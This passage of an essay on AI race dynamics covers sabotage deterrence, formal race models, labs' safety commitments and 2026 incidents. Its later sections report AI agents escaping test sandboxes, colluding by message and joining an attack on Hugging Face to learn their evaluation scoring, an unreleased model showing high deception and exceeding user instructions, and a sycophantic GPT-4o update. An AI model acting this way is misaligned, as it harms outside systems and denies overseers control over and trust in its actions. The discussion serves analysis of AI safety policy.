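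Sabotage is a more likely choice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents: the Allied operations against Germany's atomic project in the Second World War, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Mueller notes that an attack that requires very few resources may seem worth trying even if it will probably fail.

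### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that a nuclear attacker would itself be destroyed.

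The argument starts from the claim that a state building superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone if it doesn't. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before the system is built. Since the state knows this, it has little to gain from trying to build it.

The sabotage could begin with hackers quietly spoiling a training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a ladder of escalation that continues with poisoning models (corrupting what they learn) and ends with destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. If governments believe the threat, nobody may have to carry it out. To make this arrangement safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states announce their ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more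 of what happens inside them.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation, so a country can wait until someone attacks it. Under MAIM, a country has to notice a dangerous project early enough to stop it, and AI research is much harder to see than a missile launch.

Suppose a country watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. Its spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10% of the time. On average, they would flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 ordinary projects. If the country sabotaged every project they flagged, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

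Some projects would escape notice. A government could rent computers in another country or hide a project among ordinary commercial work, and the threat of sabotage would encourage it to do so. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Better software makes a training run easier to hide. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that new algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips fairly easily, but 1,200 chips fit in an ordinary office building. Destroying a data centre would also leave the researchers alive, and copies of the model would probably survive elsewhere.

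The gravest objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM would become unstable if developers learned to block covert sabotage, because missile strikes might then be the only option left. Uncertainty about who did what makes this worse. A company might not know whether its training run failed because of a bug or sabotage, and a government could retaliate for an attack that never happened. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is also sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

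Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They add that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone names the practice, so it would be better to have agreed limits. This is a good argument for those limits, since clear warnings and remote data centres would help even if deterrence failed, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work. A laggard can deter only a project it can see and reach, and it might be unable to see or reach a software-driven intelligence explosion inside one well-defended company.

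### A second power as a check on the first

Some people would welcome the laggard's AGI. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in 1944 and later explained that he thought an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. Someone who fears what one government or company would do with sole control of AGI could make the same argument today.

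The Cold War gives this argument some support. Smaller countries could play the superpowers off against each other. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union. With two AGI powers, a country that one of them threatened to cut off could turn to the other. And neither superpower used nuclear weapons once both had them, though they came close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

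Fearon offers a military reason for optimism. He guesses that once several states had AGI, it would favour the defender in conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting would help both sides, but they would help the defender more because the attacker has to cross open ground. Hacking might also discourage attacks, since a general who suspects that the enemy has hacked the army's computers cannot trust a complicated plan to work.

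Sarah Kreps goes further in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. She also expects AGI to help governments predict each other's behaviour. Brundage replies, in effect, that speed causes accidents. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, and a government that thought it was about to win would have strong reason to hide its progress.

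Such a balance works only against rivals who can be deterred. The Soviet Union and the United States could deter each other because both governments controlled their weapons and wanted to survive. A second AGI power would not deter a terrorist with a downloaded model, and it would make an accident more likely. Hall's argument is therefore strongest for someone who fears tyranny more than accidents and weakest for someone who expects AGI to escape its makers' control.

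A two-year lag gives the leader time to repair software and prepare for pandemics, but the laggard has good reason to fear domination and may attack while it still can. If the lag is only two months, the laggard has less reason to attack because it can expect to restore the balance soon, but defenders have very little time. A stable balance is most likely if both sides reach AGI at about the same time, can see that neither is about to pull away, and keep their systems under control and their weights private. War is most likely if the leader's systems start improving themselves in secret and the laggard finds out and believes it has only weeks left to act.

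## Why competition could make developers less careful

A developer whose AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could lower that chance by testing for longer, or raise it by testing less. Several researchers have mathematically modeled how a race would affect this choice.

### A race between two teams

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. That AGI works safely with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

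A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AGI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if anyone's AGI causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds a safe AGI, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AGI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning in this way is worth s − D to the follower. Losing is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AGI is safe with probability s. The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever

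s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s × e > D.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake it, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same formula. With a lead of 0.3, it gives these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
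| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in all three cases. It takes risks only because the follower would otherwise take bigger ones and win.

The model's important result is that the chance of disaster rises with enmity. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, and nobody can measure the lead or the enmity in a real race on the model's scale.

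If the disaster is extinction, and winning safely is the best possible outcome, enmity is how bad losing would be compared with extinction. A follower that expects to lose only markets and influence, which might be 1% as bad, has an enmity of 0.01, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can be completely safe. If the follower instead expects a permanent dictatorship 80% as bad as extinction, its enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 62.5%. Believing that coming second would be a catastrophe therefore makes a disaster more likely, whether or not the belief is true.

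In this version of the model, the follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. If the United States is ahead, Beijing's fear of an American victory forces American developers to cut corners, so American talk of using AGI to undermine autocracies could make American AGI less safe by adding to that fear. If China were ahead, American fear of a Chinese victory would put the same pressure on Chinese developers.

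Supporters of racing can also use the formula to make their case. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, which fits Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives the leader time to work on safety. But a country that speeds up gets a longer lead only if its rival doesn't speed up as much.

### What the teams know, and how much luck matters

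Armstrong and colleagues also looked at races in which the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so a high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
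|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, because a team that might already be ahead has less reason to gamble. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones don't, so the worst accidents happen when both teams are weak. If each team knows both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing", although the first row shows that when a team knows its own capability, also knowing its rival's may make it safer.

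More competitors usually make things worse. When every team knows the others' capabilities, with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a team strong enough to stay ahead while being careful. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

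In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. A state whose score is higher by some gap wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a gap of 0.1, the state in front wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

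A state has little reason to cut corners if a small gain in score hardly improves its chances of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that knowing a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks, while one that learns it is close behind may take more. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy if m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

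The history of the atomic bomb partly supports this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending far more and sharing far less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the decision to test the bomb in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. That example is weaker because calculations had made this look very unlikely, and because Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear that Germany would get the bomb first was not the reason for going ahead.

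The missile example has a different weakness. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time Americans learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example shows that a country can race against a lead that doesn't exist, but it doesn't show that racing makes a country take fewer precautions with each missile it builds.

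Emery-Xu and colleagues make two further changes that matter for AGI. First, they assume the loser can also cause a disaster, which a laggard could do by building its own AGI. Both sides then spend less on safety, because part of the benefit of each side's caution goes to the other. Second, they assume some states care less about a disaster than others. A democracy is less careful when racing such a state than when racing another democracy. If Americans believe China is reckless, that belief alone could make American developers less careful.

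### Laggards who gamble

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, an exact tie is the most dangerous position when everyone's capability is known. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader.

In one model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period they can wait, deploy a weaker version that they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. The laggard can win if it deploys early and gets lucky. If it is far behind and its technology rarely works, it gives up. If its technology might work and it badly wants to avoid losing, it takes the risk of deploying early. The leader may then deploy early too, before the laggard can cause a disaster. Once the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes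 more careful.

Which result applies to the United States and China depends on whether a laggard with an unfinished AGI could beat the leader. If it could, a lag of several months might be more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead, but they think reducing enmity may work better.

They also find that safer technology can lead to more accidents. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it before fully mastering it. At that risk, both states avoid it. If researchers cut the risk to 16%, both states deploy it, and the overall chance of disaster rises. This matters less at high enmity, because both states may already be using the most powerful version, in which case making it safer reduces the overall risk.

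How soon someone can win also affects how careful developers are. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models a population of developers who tend to copy whichever behaviour has paid off. If dominance is close, those who ignore safety win and others imitate them. If it is far away, there is time for setbacks and penalties to hurt careless developers. Under some conditions in a long race, society in the model would even benefit from more risk-taking, because the danger is small and caution delays the benefits. Rules that suit a short race could therefore do harm in a long one.

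These models differ on ties, information and the effect of safer technology, but more enmity does not make the race safer in any of the three that include it.

### A disaster that everyone shares

It might seem that a sufficiently terrible disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. Suppose AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first, deploying it costs I, and it works safely with probability π. If it fails, each side suffers harm H. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

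- **Deploying first:** πV − (1 − π)H − I
- **Letting the rival deploy first:** −(1 − π)H

The expected harm, (1 − π)H, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large H is.

Let π be 0.5, I be 10, H be 100 and V be 60. Deploying first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and letting the rival go first is worth −50. A rational state therefore deploys, although both sides would be better off with the 0 they would get if neither did. The same thing happens for any V between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If H rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020, so a worse disaster makes it larger.

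This result depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if you don't. Suppose instead that it will do so with probability q. Waiting then costs only q(1 − π)H on average, and deploying first is better only if

V > [I + (1 − q)(1 − π)H] / π.

With the same values of I and π, AGI has to be worth more than the following amounts before a state deploys it:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
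|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 |

The size of the disaster affects the required value in every row except the first. When H is 1,000, even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back makes the required value six times as high. Tan is writing about the last stage of a race, when it may be reasonable to expect the rival to go ahead. Tan accepts that a state would consider the harm again if it had reliable proof that the rival couldn't deploy yet. But the harm also matters if the rival could deploy and might not. A government that tells its people that China will certainly build AGI, whatever the consequences, is telling them to ignore the size of the disaster.

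The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally safe. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of working safely and its rival's only 40%. With H at 100, it would be indifferent between deploying an AGI worth nothing to it and letting the rival go first, and it would prefer to deploy an AGI of any positive value. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AGI could be the keenest to build it, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, although they can't both be right. A state that thought its rival was safer would have a reason to wait.

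Tan predicts that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only make people raise their estimate of H. That seems too pessimistic, because an accident that frightened both governments might also make each think the other more likely to stop, which makes a large difference in the table above. But the accident could have the opposite effect if each government blamed the other's carelessness.

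In Tan's model, sharing the benefits of a safe AGI is a more reliable remedy. If the side that came second received half of them, neither side would have a reason to hurry.

### What a race takes from safety research

The models reduce safety to a few numbers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe more of what developers would lose. They argue that a race brings three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. Earlier arms races had the first two, but people did not worry that the weapons would develop aims of their own.

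Safe AGI is harder to build than AGI that merely works, and a race leaves researchers less time for safety and moves people and computers away from it. A race also encourages secrecy. If an American laboratory finds that a common training method produces systems that deceive their makers, Chinese developers who use the same method need to know, but a government trying to win the race might want to keep the discovery to itself. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to discuss whether to take the risk at all.

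Even responsible developers will disagree about which systems are safe enough, and in a race the least cautious one sets the level of risk for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one goes ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably had no chance of reaching AGI first, but more than one did.

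Even without an agreement, a country can try to reduce this risk by sharing what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that each state has a reason to do so, because none benefits if its rival loses control of AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Stafford and colleagues warn that such help might tempt a cautious rival to deploy sooner. That is less of a concern if the rival is already racing as fast as it can.

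### Whether safety and speed really conflict

All of this assumes that safety slows a developer down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that teams already have a reason to take some precautions, because an unsafe AI wouldn't be much use. A company can't sell an AI agent that deletes its customers' files, and a general wouldn't want a drone that might attack its own side.

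The two-team model can include this objection. If complete safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of 1, the leader's safety becomes D/(k × e). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. If safety didn't lower the score at all, the leader would be completely safe whatever the follower feared. Finding ways to make AI safe with less effect on a team's score could therefore help as much as reducing enmity, as long as the competitors adopt them.

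Developers already have a reason to do the safety work that pays for itself. Competition gives them a reason to skip the rest, which probably includes the work needed to prevent the most dangerous failures. Customers notice within a day if a system deletes their files, but they can't tell when a system behaves well only because it isn't yet powerful enough to do otherwise, so they won't pay a company extra to check.

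Another objection is that safety researchers need the most capable systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons this might be true. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems could do much of the safety research themselves. For example, OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human and use it to align more powerful systems (make them act as their makers intend).

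These are good reasons not to stop all AI development for years and expect researchers to use the time well, but they are much weaker reasons to race. Researchers need time with a capable system before its successor arrives. If each new generation takes 12 months to study and a race produces one every four months, they fall another eight months behind with each generation. Using AI to do the safety research could shorten the 12 months, but a developer that feared losing would want to use that AI to build the next system instead.

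Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues for a faster and more open race mainly as a way to avoid war. She starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each was very unsure about the other. AI could be worse, because progress is harder to see and private companies may act in ways their governments don't expect.

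On this view, ten years of secretive work on near-AGI systems would give states many more chances to blunder into war than two years of fast, fairly open progress. Kreps suggests that once AGI exists, governments might use it to simulate how a rival would react to a blockade or new sanctions, and that rivals whose simulations gave similar results would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power each project uses. Even if nobody hid this information, the findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it would make the race more dangerous once a small lead was likely to decide it. Openness might therefore calm rivals in the early years but alarm them near the end, when each could see that the other was only weeks from AGI.

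Kreps also assumed, in September 2025, that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on them, better and more cheaply. If Brundage is roughly right, there is no long uncertain period left to shorten, and going faster would mostly leave less time for testing. If AGI is decades away, Kreps's concern about miscalculation is more serious. Even then, governments could reduce the uncertainty by letting others see more of their work, without speeding up AGI.

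## Whether competition has made developers less careful

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fierce competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. The result today may be a flawed consumer product, but he argues that the harm will grow as the systems get stronger and could include a catastrophic security failure. He expects countries to behave in the same way, although the corner-cutting he already sees is by companies.

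Showing that a company tested too little isn't enough to prove Brundage right, because the company may have had reasons other than competition. It also matters who the rival was. If OpenAI hurries because of Google, that is little evidence that fear of China makes anyone less careful.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its new models from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one of them called this reckless. OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

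OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker. This defence is partly reasonable, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, but some problems still take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that it had taken two months to discover certain dangerous abilities.

The timing fits Brundage's argument. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT made chatbots a big business, so it began testing the model under much less commercial pressure than it faced in 2025.

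In an earlier case with a clearer deadline, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date, The Washington Post reported in July 2024. The launch came the day before Google's annual developer conference. If OpenAI was hurrying because of a rival, that rival was almost certainly another Californian company.

Some lapses come from misjudging evidence rather than from haste. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they told it. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials had liked it. The company later admitted this was the wrong decision.

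### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025. A new clause also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

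These clauses allow companies to be less careful in future, but they don't show that companies are less careful now. Any competitor could trigger them, whether Chinese or American.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 pledge not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. Many people had understood the pledge as a promise to stop alone if necessary, although an earlier version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list by itself.

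Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for giving up the pledge. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said he saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

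In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competitors. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the trials finish. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest security requirements alone. RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

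A company with no competitors would have faced both problems, but it could have kept its pledge by waiting until the tests and the security were good enough. Competition made waiting a serious disadvantage, which is why the withdrawal is the best-documented case of a company weakening a safety promise because of its rivals.

Anthropic retained some promises that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

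| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to having one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To be at least as safe as these competitors, and to delay until it is |
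| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles the two-team model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. None of the promises requires a delay in a close race against one careless competitor, the situation people who worry about racing fear most. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time.

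In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow. They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Decisions to go slower

OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 suggests that competition does not always override caution. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused training of its most advanced models that month and moved resources to safety work, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment in which developers test a model). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical"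 level of hacking ability in the company's framework.

The new precautions included monitoring the models, which took about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Chips used for monitoring aren't available for research or customers, so the company gave up capacity it could have used to compete in a close race.

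On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI withheld the model because of its own tests, even though competition would have favoured a release.

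OpenAI may also have had less flattering reasons for holding the model back. As Beaumont (2026) points out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the delay was partly good business. OpenAI was short of computing power as well. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan earlier that month. OpenAI also lost little time, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

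OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It has since proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards work before they go beyond agreed levels of capability. In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Anthropic made much the same complaint in February, but OpenAI had already slowed down when it made its own.

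Anthropic's main example of acting alone is Amodei's commitment in September to give independent evaluators about the same access as employees, whether or not the company's competitors did so. A team from METR began work in October, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced.

METR's first results from this access came out on November 5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

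Competition still limited what everyone else could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". It may well be right, and keeping such information from competitors could even make the race safer. But the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

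The political communication scholar Dave Karpf is skeptical of the arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that embedded supervisors work in banks because governments require them and can impose fines, whereas Anthropic can revise its commitments when they get in its way. Karpf also notes that Amodei, despite his concerns, has not delayed the company's plans to go public. Letting evaluators in slows a company down very little, so this commitment is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a safety measure that made it lose the lead.

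In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He hopes that good practices will spread because competitors want to attract the same staff and customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't. His larger objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that a company that races to the front to set a good example also makes everyone else race faster.

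### What caused the break-ins

The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents entered outside systems during tests, superficially resemble the accidents Brundage predicted, but the investigations describe other causes. METR found in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

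Anthropic examined its own four cases in September. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

Haste may explain some of this. People in a hurry are more likely to leave a test connected to the internet, but people with plenty of time do it too. To blame competition, an investigator would need to know which checks the companies skipped and who wanted the results sooner. OpenAI's extra monitoring is suggestive, because the company added it only after something had gone wrong. It may have monitored less earlier to save computing power, or it may not have realised how much monitoring it needed.

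Similar incidents at several companies don't settle the question either. The companies compete, but they also train their models in similar ways, rewarding them for finishing difficult tasks. A single developer with no rivals could have used the same methods and produced the same behaviour.

### Games about AI races

Because real decisions have so many possible causes, some researchers have turned to role-play. In *Intelligence Rising*, small teams play governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years. They decide what to research, what to release and whom to cooperate with, and facilitators work out the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators saw in 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

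Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and good endings almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Theft of AI systems mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

RAND has run exercises set at a later stage, after something has gone wrong. In its *Robot Insurgency* scenario, participants play senior American officials responding to a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own is responsible. The response they prefer depends heavily on who or what is responsible. The exercise is useful preparation for a crisis, but it doesn't test whether competition makes one more likely.

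Playing a game can reveal an option that nobody had considered, or show officials that they don't know whom to call, but it can't measure how often real companies would cut corners. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* decided in advance how dangerous AI could become and what would make it safer, so a bad ending partly reflects their assumptions. The players also risk nothing, so they might be more careful at work than in the game, or cooperate less when investors are waiting for results.

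### Companies and countries

The clearest example of a foreign rival changing an American company's schedule is from January 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model caused a sensation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. He did not say OpenAI would test them less. He was responding to a popular product, and might have done the same if Google had released it.

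Companies do cite foreign rivals among their reasons for not stopping altogether. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In November Amodei rejected a halt partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. These statements show how Anthropic justifies continuing to build AI, but not that fear of China has shortened any particular test.

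Rivalry between countries might also make developers less careful by influencing governments. One of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy was that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness, which made safety rules less likely. If fear of China contributed to that shift, it indirectly contributed to Anthropic withdrawing its pledge, although domestic worries about growth could have had the same effect.

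Yet a government that wants to win can still be cautious about what its companies release. In June the Trump administration, which has also talked of winning, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI, so there is no record of how careful a national AGI project would be. The space race offers a rough comparison. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and NASA flight director Gene Kranz said he and his colleagues had been too keen on the schedule. Three months later the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on Soyuz 1, although every uncrewed test flight had gone wrong. The spacecraft's parachute failed and he died.

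Both countries then spent about a year and a half fixing these spacecraft before flying people in them again, though neither had promised the other to wait. National rivalry had probably made them careless, but visible deaths made them careful again before the race was over. An AGI project might get no such warning, or might get one that its government could keep secret.

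## What race rhetoric says about China, and how accurate it is

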